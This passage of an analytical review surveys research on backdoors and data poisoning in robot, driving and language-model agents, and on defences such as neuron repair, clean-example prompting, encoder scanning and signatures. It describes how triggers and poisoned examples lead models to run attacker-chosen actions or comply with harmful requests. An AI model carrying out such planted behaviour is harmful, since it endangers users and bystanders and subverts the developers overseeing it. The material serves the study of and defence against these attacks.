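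They also tested a defence in which a second language model blocked any command that did not match the user's instruction. The attack's success rate fell to about 20%, but the delay between instruction and movement rose from less than one second to eight or nine. That delay might be acceptable for a robot tidying a room, but not for a moving vehicle. The check would also have trouble with the Beihang attack, because a call to a function that supposedly slows the car matches an instruction to drive slowly.

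Other studies use objects as triggers. *TrojanRobot*, a 2024 attack on robot arms, uses visual cues to activate a compromised model. dblp lists the paper among Aishan Liu's publications, but Liu Xianglong is not an author. *BEAT* plants object triggers in agents controlled by vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. When such an agent sees the object, it carries out a series of actions chosen by the attacker. Objects are harder to use than words because they look different as the angle and lighting change, and the model has to learn to recognise them in all those conditions. The Beihang attack avoids most of this difficulty by relying on the robot's existing vision system, but the full-size vehicle's two failures show that some of it remains.

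It is less clear whether poisoned examples would work on newer models. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses BadChain, an attack that inserts malicious steps into worked examples. Models with stronger reasoning were more susceptible to it, which fits the Beihang group's suspicion about Gemini. Hu and colleagues add that such attacks become less effective when people examine the examples rigorously.

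*BackdoorAgent* (2026) reports success rates for six backdoor attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model newer than those in the Beihang study. The rates ranged from 57.7% to 95.3% in driving tasks and from 3.7% to 98.0% in programming tasks, but none exceeded 9% in web browsing. They vary so much between attacks and tasks that the Beihang figures cannot be assumed to hold for another model.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) examines backdoors in two small Qwen3.5 models running inside Claude Code, Codex and Pi, tools that let a language model write and run software. The attacker again needs to fine-tune the model, but one graphics processor was enough for all the training.

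Neither these studies nor the group's later work seems to repeat the contextual attack on a current model. dblp lists Liu Xianglong as an author of two 2025 papers on the safety of embodied agents. AGENTSAFE is a benchmark for how agents respond to hazardous instructions, and RoboSafe is a method of protecting agents with executable safety rules.

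## Defences and the risk in third-party models

A developer who learns that a network has a backdoor can discard the network, but may not be able to afford to train another. The alternative is to find and repair the neurons responsible. *BDefects4NN* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper Liu Xianglong co-wrote, tests how well existing tools do this. Its database contains 1,654 infected image classifiers, each with a record of where its backdoor is.

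### Finding a backdoor inside a network

Ordinary poisoning can change weights anywhere in a network, so there is usually no known set of backdoored neurons to test a tool against. Xiao and colleagues created such sets by confining each backdoor to neurons they chose. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how much each one helped the network recognise the attacker's target class, then worked down the ranking to form 55 groups. Each group contained either one or two neurons per layer or 5%, 10% or 20% of each layer's neurons.

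They used four attacks. For three, including *BadNets*, they trained the network on poisoned images but let only the chosen neurons and the final classification layer change. For the fourth, they replaced the chosen neurons with a small separate network trained to recognise the trigger.

As a check, they switched off the chosen neurons and kept an infected network only if the attack success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. This left 1,654 of 2,640 candidates across four network designs and three datasets. Attacks on these networks succeeded 99.28% of the time on average. Switching off the chosen neurons reduced that figure by 88.79 points and ordinary accuracy by 10.07 points, so the labels seem broadly right.

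Some of the networks had accuracy low enough to make a careful customer suspicious. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, one design had an accuracy of 91.54% when the backdoor occupied one or two neurons per layer, but 62.67% when it occupied a fifth of the neurons in each layer.

Xiao and colleagues then ran six tools on the infected networks and used 5% of the clean training data to fine-tune the neurons each tool identified. The overlap score in the table is 100% when a tool identifies exactly the infected neurons. The score gives more weight to the neurons that contribute most to the backdoor, and it falls when a tool flags uninfected ones.

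| Tool | Neurons it treats as suspicious | Overlap score | Average time | Fall in attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | Those that amplify small changes in their input | 41.80% | 6 seconds | 90.32 points |
| ANP | Those most sensitive to small changes in their weights | 36.05% | 389 seconds | 85.55 points |
| SLICER | Those that contribute little on clean images | 12.48% | 2,474 seconds | 32.55 points |
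| deepmufl | Those that stand out when the tool alters the network and retests it | 7.23% | 22,830 seconds | 34.72 points |
| Neural Cleanse | Those that react most to a reconstructed trigger | 5.97% | 716 seconds | 3.88 points |
| Fine-Pruning | Those that are quiet on clean images | 2.31% | 10 seconds | 1.67 points |

The paper's abstract describes the tools as having "limited effectiveness", and their average overlap score was only 17.64%. CLP and ANP often selected the wrong neurons, but fine-tuning the neurons they selected still removed most of the backdoor, and average accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

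Deleting neurons reduced accuracy much more. On average, accuracy fell by about 29 points with CLP and about 16 with ANP. Even when Xiao and colleagues deleted exactly the infected neurons, it fell by about 21 points, because many of those neurons also contributed to the model's normal function.

Xiao and colleagues set most of the tools to report as many neurons in each layer as were actually infected, a number that a real developer would not know. CLP also depended on the backdoor being small. Its overlap score averaged 81.83% for the smallest groups and 18.80% for the largest. Backdoors confined in this way may not behave like those from ordinary poisoning, although Xiao and colleagues point out that CLP and ANP had also done best in earlier tests on fully poisoned networks.

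The results were worse outside image classification. Xiao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a lane detector, using two traffic cones as the trigger, and another in ChatGLM, a six-billion-parameter language model they had trained to judge film reviews. They tried only Fine-Pruning on these, because the other tools did not directly apply. The cones increased the lane detector's average error in direction from 0.6 to 24.8 degrees, and neither deleting the suspected neurons nor fine-tuning them reduced the error by as much as 9 degrees. In ChatGLM, deleting the neurons left the attack success rate at 99.63%. Fine-tuning them reduced it to zero, but the model could no longer judge reviews at all.

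### Adding clean examples to a poisoned prompt

None of these tools would help against poisoned demonstrations, which leave the network's weights unchanged. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a defence for this case. Aishan Liu is an author, but Liu Xianglong is not.

They propose that a model given a partly poisoned prompt infers both the real task and the attacker's rule, and that its answer depends on how much weight it gives to each. They derive an upper limit of 1/(*r* + 1) on the probability that the attack succeeds, where *r* is the weight on the task divided by the weight on the attack. The limit is 50% when the weights are equal and 10% when the task has nine times the weight of the attack.

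The ratio *r* is proportional to *p* × *aᵐ* × *bⁿ*, where *p* is the model's initial leaning towards the task, *m* is the number of poisoned examples in the prompt and *n* is the number of clean ones. Each poisoned example fits the attacker's rule better than the real task, so *a* is below 1 and reduces the ratio. A clean example fits the task at least as well as the attacker's rule, so *b* is at least 1. The defender does not know which examples are poisoned, but can still add clean ones and choose those with a high *b*.

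ICLShield chooses half of its examples by similarity and half by confidence. The first half are those whose numerical representations are closest to that of the poisoned prompt. They are likely to resemble the trigger but have the correct answer, which is evidence against the attacker's rule. The second half are those the model already answers correctly with high probability. The defender needs a supply of trustworthy examples to choose from, but does not need to know the trigger.

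The limit is better read as a guide to choosing examples than as a guarantee. Its proof treats the two weights as independent, which is hard to reconcile with a model that splits probability between two explanations, since more weight on one means less on the other. The proof also assumes the model always gives the correct answer when it follows the task and the attacker's answer when it follows the attack.

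In the main experiments, ICLShield reduced attack success by 29.14 points on average. An older defence that deletes unusual words reduced it by 3.47 points, and another that translates the text into another language and back reduced it by 3.06. On one small model that classified film reviews, adding examples chosen for similarity alone cut the attack's success rate from 92.19% to 43.89%. Choosing them for confidence alone cut it to 38.50%, and using both criteria cut it to 35.97%. Randomly chosen examples helped much less, and adding more than six examples brought little further benefit.

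The defence worked less well in some tests. On arithmetic problems, the attack still succeeded 64.29% of the time against LLaMA-3-8B, down from 98.33%. With OPT-66B, the largest open model tested, it still succeeded 76.35% of the time, and the model's accuracy on reviews fell from 87.64% to 68.59%. Several smaller models lost more than ten points of accuracy in sorting news articles. The seemingly good results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mean little, since the attack succeeded less than 12% of the time even without a defence.

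Liu Xianglong's group tried clean examples as a defence against its own attack, with little success. ICLShield might do better, but Ren and colleagues tested it on classification, text generation and reasoning, not on programs for robots.

### Scanning vision-language models

The text encoder of a vision-language model turns a caption into numbers that the model can compare with an image. Developers reuse these encoders in image search, image generators and chat systems. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMDET, a tool that scans the encoders for backdoors. It needs access to the weights, but no information about the training data, the trigger or how the encoder will be used.

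The scanner exploits a side effect of the backdoor. Normally, the encoder represents each word in a sentence somewhat differently. When the sentence contains a trigger, the encoder attends to the trigger so strongly that the representations of all the words become alike. Because there are too many combinations of words to try every possible trigger, AMDET searches for a set of numbers that has the same effect when inserted at the start of ordinary sentences.

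In tests on 3,600 backdoored and clean models, AMDET achieved an F1 score of 89.90%, a measure that is high only when a scanner finds most of the backdoors and raises few false alarms. A scan took about five minutes on one consumer graphics card. The method covers only fixed text triggers that produce the same target regardless of the rest of the sentence, so it would not find a visual trigger like the false banana.

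Wang and colleagues also found patterns in OpenAI's official CLIP model that behave like backdoors, although nobody planted them. They added a filter to distinguish these patterns from deliberate attacks. The filter matters because backdoored models are presumably rare among those people download. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would raise about ten false alarms for every backdoored model.

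Another approach prevents the backdoor from forming. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for developers who fine-tune a vision-language model on data that may be poisoned. During training, the method changes colours, flips pictures and drops or replaces words, and teaches the model to treat the altered and original versions alike. It also suppresses parts of the adapter that react unusually strongly. The method reduced the success rates of seven attacks to nearly zero, and training took less than 15% more computing resources.

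The method relies on triggers being brittle. The Beihang group's mud trigger has no fixed shape, and the group's trigger words extend to synonyms, so both might survive such changes better. Xun and colleagues also leave the main image and language components frozen. Their method protects a developer from poisoned fine-tuning data, which is a different problem from a backdoor already in the downloaded model.

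### The supply-chain argument

The Beihang group's warnings about third-party models depend on four claims: that developers reuse outside components, that a backdoor can survive this reuse, that users cannot readily detect it, and that an attacker can get an infected component to them. All four must hold for the same attack, but the evidence for them often comes from different experiments. Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for weak evidence for another.

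Reuse is easiest to establish for models, since developers normally build on somebody else's backbone or text encoder. The case is weaker for prompts. Ren and colleagues point to shared templates and to agent systems whose users do not fully control the examples, but a robot's prompt in the Beihang tests contained eight examples, few enough for a developer to write without outside help. Liu and colleagues warn of risks to "millions of downstream embodied agents", arguing that outside companies supply most publicly available language models. Where the models come from is little evidence of how many robots run programs written from a stranger's examples.

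A developer can respond to the risk of reusing third-party models by depending on fewer suppliers and keeping a provenance record, which lists the base model, datasets, later fine-tuning and outside code in each system. If somebody finds a backdoor in a popular component, the developer can use the record to identify which products contain it, though the backdoor must still be removed separately.

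The false-banana experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can survive a change of task, though fine-tuning the backbone greatly weakened it. Liu and colleagues list resistance to fine-tuning as a problem for future work. Fine-tuning is therefore the natural defence, and the results with CLP and ANP suggest that it can work even when applied to only some of the neurons. It is less dependable in other cases, such as the lane detectors and ChatGLM. For a contextual backdoor, the remedy is to delete the poisoned examples from the prompt.

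Whether users can detect a backdoor depends on the kind of model and trigger. Two of three detection tests missed the false banana, and code reviewers found nothing suspicious in the robots' programs until they could read the hidden function. However, these tests used older tools against a new attack. AMDET shows that a tailored scanner can do well, and five minutes is little time for a developer about to build a product on a model. But its success does not extend to backdoors with other kinds of trigger, and an attacker can choose the kind after reading about the scanner. Users who cannot detect a backdoor may still limit the damage by fine-tuning the model anyway, or by monitoring what the finished system does, as in the group's driving test.

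### How an infected model could reach its users

Both central Beihang papers describe an attacker who offers an infected model on a look-alike download page. The main objection is that a real attacker would find it harder to reach users who download the weights from the official site and verify them, as the pre-trained trojan paper acknowledges in its ethics statement.

A digital signature makes that verification possible. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since the publisher signed it. An attacker who copies the web page still cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file without the private key. Signatures are therefore a strong defence against the look-alike page, provided that users know which key to trust and check the signature.

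A signed model can still contain a backdoor, because the signature proves only the model's origin. The publisher may have planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. In the second case, an honest company would sign the infected model, and everyone who downloaded the official version would get the backdoor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined how much data an attacker would have to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

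Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered instead. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Poisoning rates can therefore be a misleading measure of how difficult an attack is. That may apply to the false-banana attack too, but its main experiments used only one pre-training dataset, so they cannot show whether a larger one would require more poisoned images.

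The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. It also held when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present.

These experiments support the claim about access but do not settle it. Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether a company's filters would have removed them. In its summary, Anthropic limits the main finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A planted defect in a robot's program would be a more complicated behaviour, and the study does not estimate how many documents that might take. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

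Only the company that trains a model is well placed to respond to this threat. Liu and colleagues regard cleaning the data as impractical for users, who usually cannot see it. Even users with access would need a long time to find a few hundred bad items among hundreds of millions. But the company can control where its data comes from and search it for repeated oddities, such as the false banana's blank backgrounds.

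Malicious code in files on model-sharing sites is a separate danger from backdoored weights. Some file formats can contain code as well as weights, and this code runs when a developer loads the model. Scanners can look for such code, and formats that store only numbers exclude it, but neither measure protects against a backdoor in the weights. Finding a malicious file is also not evidence that backdoored weights are in circulation.

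The contextual attack is even harder to deliver, because blocking either the poisoned examples or the hidden function stops it. A robot that accepts only signed software would reject the function unless the attacker worked for the manufacturer or had stolen its signing key.
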